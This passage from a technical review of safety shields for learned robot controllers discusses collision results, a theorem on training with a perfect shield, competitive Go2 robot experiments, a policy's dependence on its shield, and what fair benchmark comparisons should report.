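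The measured improvement also depends on how a collision is defined. Agarwal and Raghunathan counted as a collision any disturbance that moved the hazard more than a millimetre from its intended position. Counting only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard gives a larger relative improvement, with the collision rate falling from 53.85% to 13.17%. On a real arm with a hand-carried hazard, runs with contact fell from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. If the shield had no effect, a difference in contacts at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

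The shield corrected about a quarter of the commands. The policy plans ten movements at a time and gets no feedback on these corrections until it plans again. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest this can keep it from finding another route. One way to address this is to train the policy with the shield in place.

### Training with the shield on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect shield, which changes only commands that could take the machine out of the maximal safe set, does not hinder learning in the long run. Many researchers have assumed that shields do hinder learning, because a shield stops the policy from trying things.

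The proof has two steps. First, a perfect shield never alters a safe policy's commands, so every safe policy achieves the same return (total reward) with the shield as without it. Second, any policy run through the shield behaves safely, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The best return with the shield therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. The theorem also assumes that training starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics and rewards don't change over time.

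The theorem does not cover early shields because they change some safe commands. If the fastest lap requires braking at the last possible moment, a policy trained under an early shield will never learn to drive it.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, with five training runs per method. A shield that simulated the backup allowed no violations during training, and the final policies scored as well as or better than unshielded ones. A shield that used only a learned value allowed some violations, though fewer than either unshielded method. The car can always stop, so the backup can easily end in a safe state.

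*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the approach to two Unitree Go2 robots that race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained one policy with a gradual shield in place and compared it with policies that learned safety through penalties or limits. They also tried adding the same shield to those policies after training. These are some of the results, over 31,200 simulated games per entry:

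| Policy | Equal roles: wins / safe games | Attack and defence: wins / safe games |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the shield | 76.5% / 90.0% | 77.5% / 87.9% |
| Training episodes ended at each failure | 56.0% / 84.2% | 68.1% / 69.7% |
| The same, shield added later | 51.3% / 87.6% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
| Adjustable penalty for failures | 37.2% / 69.1% | 63.0% / 67.6% |
| The same, shield added later | 44.6% / 91.5% | 49.5% / 75.7% |

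In the attack-and-defence game, adding the shield late lowered one policy's win rate by 22 percentage points and did not make it safer. The researchers attribute the weak results of late shielding to the policies repeatedly proposing unsafe commands, which the shield must constantly override. Results for the unshielded policies varied widely between training runs, but the advantage of training with the shield is large in both games.

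A real Go2 trained with the shield achieved its goal in 14 of 20 rounds against a human opponent, compared with 11 of 20 for the best alternative. That difference is too small to show by itself that the shield is better.

Such a policy may come to depend on its shield. During training the shield steadied the robot whenever it approached danger, so the policy had less need to learn to stay safe without it. The theorem allows complete dependence, because if a perfect shield turns "full throttle at the wall" into full braking, both proposals earn the same reward and an optimal policy may settle on either. A policy that settled on full throttle would be dangerous if the shield had to shut down, as Auto GCAS does when a supporting sensor fails.

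A small penalty for each override would discourage such proposals. The penalty need not reduce the best achievable return if the shield is perfect, because the policy can propose the command that the shield would have sent. With an imperfect shield, it might make the policy too conservative. Running the trained policy in simulation with the shield switched off would directly test how much the policy depends on the shield. The competitive-robot experiments did not include this test, so how much their policies depend on the shield is unknown.

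### What small benchmarks can and cannot show

Researchers often start with a pendulum or a cart and pole, because they can solve these systems exactly by computer and see where a learned shield is wrong. Hsu and colleagues chose a car with five state variables for the same reason, and could not have measured their critic's errors without an exact solution.

Small systems are much less useful for ranking shields, because every method may pass the test. On Oh and colleagues' pendulum, even a barrier that ignored the motor's limit had no failures. In Goodall and Belardinelli's cart-and-pole tests, all three shields and a method without a shield reached the top score. Both systems also lack the changing foot contacts that make walking robots hard to protect.

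Many tests also draw their disturbances from the range or distribution used in design, as Oh and colleagues did with their four-legged robot. Such a test can reveal mistakes in the design, but not what happens when the design assumptions are wrong.

Published shields also offer very different guarantees under the same name:

| Shield | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
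| Hsu and colleagues' tube check, looking 50 steps ahead | The next 51 steps, against every disturbance within the bound | Later steps, unless the tube ends in a set that stays safe |
| Adaptive car-following shield | A 90% target for covering the prediction error at one step | The chance of a safe run |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's arm shield | The barrier condition at the hazard's latest estimated position | Movement between updates, and steps where no command satisfies the condition |

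When no command satisfies the condition, Agarwal and Raghunathan's software sends the policy's own command, so they present the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes stronger evidence, a neural safety function that has passed formal verification, but its simulated tests with sensing errors and delays are still experiments. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) grades guarantees by level, but a grade is informative only alongside its assumptions.

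### What a fair comparison should report

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, argues for judging runtime safeguards by the quality of their interventions as well as by task success. Or heads a technology company and offers a framework, not test results, but the experiments above support the point. A useful report would include at least the following:

| Quantity | What to report |
|---|---|
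| Safe rate | Share of runs without failure, with the number and length of runs and the definition of failure |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps changed, with the size and abruptness of the changes |
| Task success | All four combinations of completed or failed, safe or unsafe |
| Disturbance bound | Limits on forces, model errors, delays and measurement errors, fixed before testing |
| Results beyond the bound | Safe rate and task success as each disturbance grows past its limit |

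Researchers should test every shield with the same task controller and starting states, and against an opponent newly trained to defeat that shield. They should also vary each shield's main setting, such as its threshold, α or β. Comparing a cautious setting of one design with a permissive setting of another shows little about the designs. It is fairer to compare how much each shield interferes at the same safe rate, such as 99%.

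Results beyond the bound matter because real disturbances can exceed it, and two shields that are both perfect at 50 newtons may differ greatly at 60. Hsu and colleagues tested their backup controllers this way, without a shield, by raising the disturbance limit step by step. The performance of controllers trained with no disturbance or with random ones deteriorated quickly, while the one trained against the strongest opponent stayed close to the exact solution.
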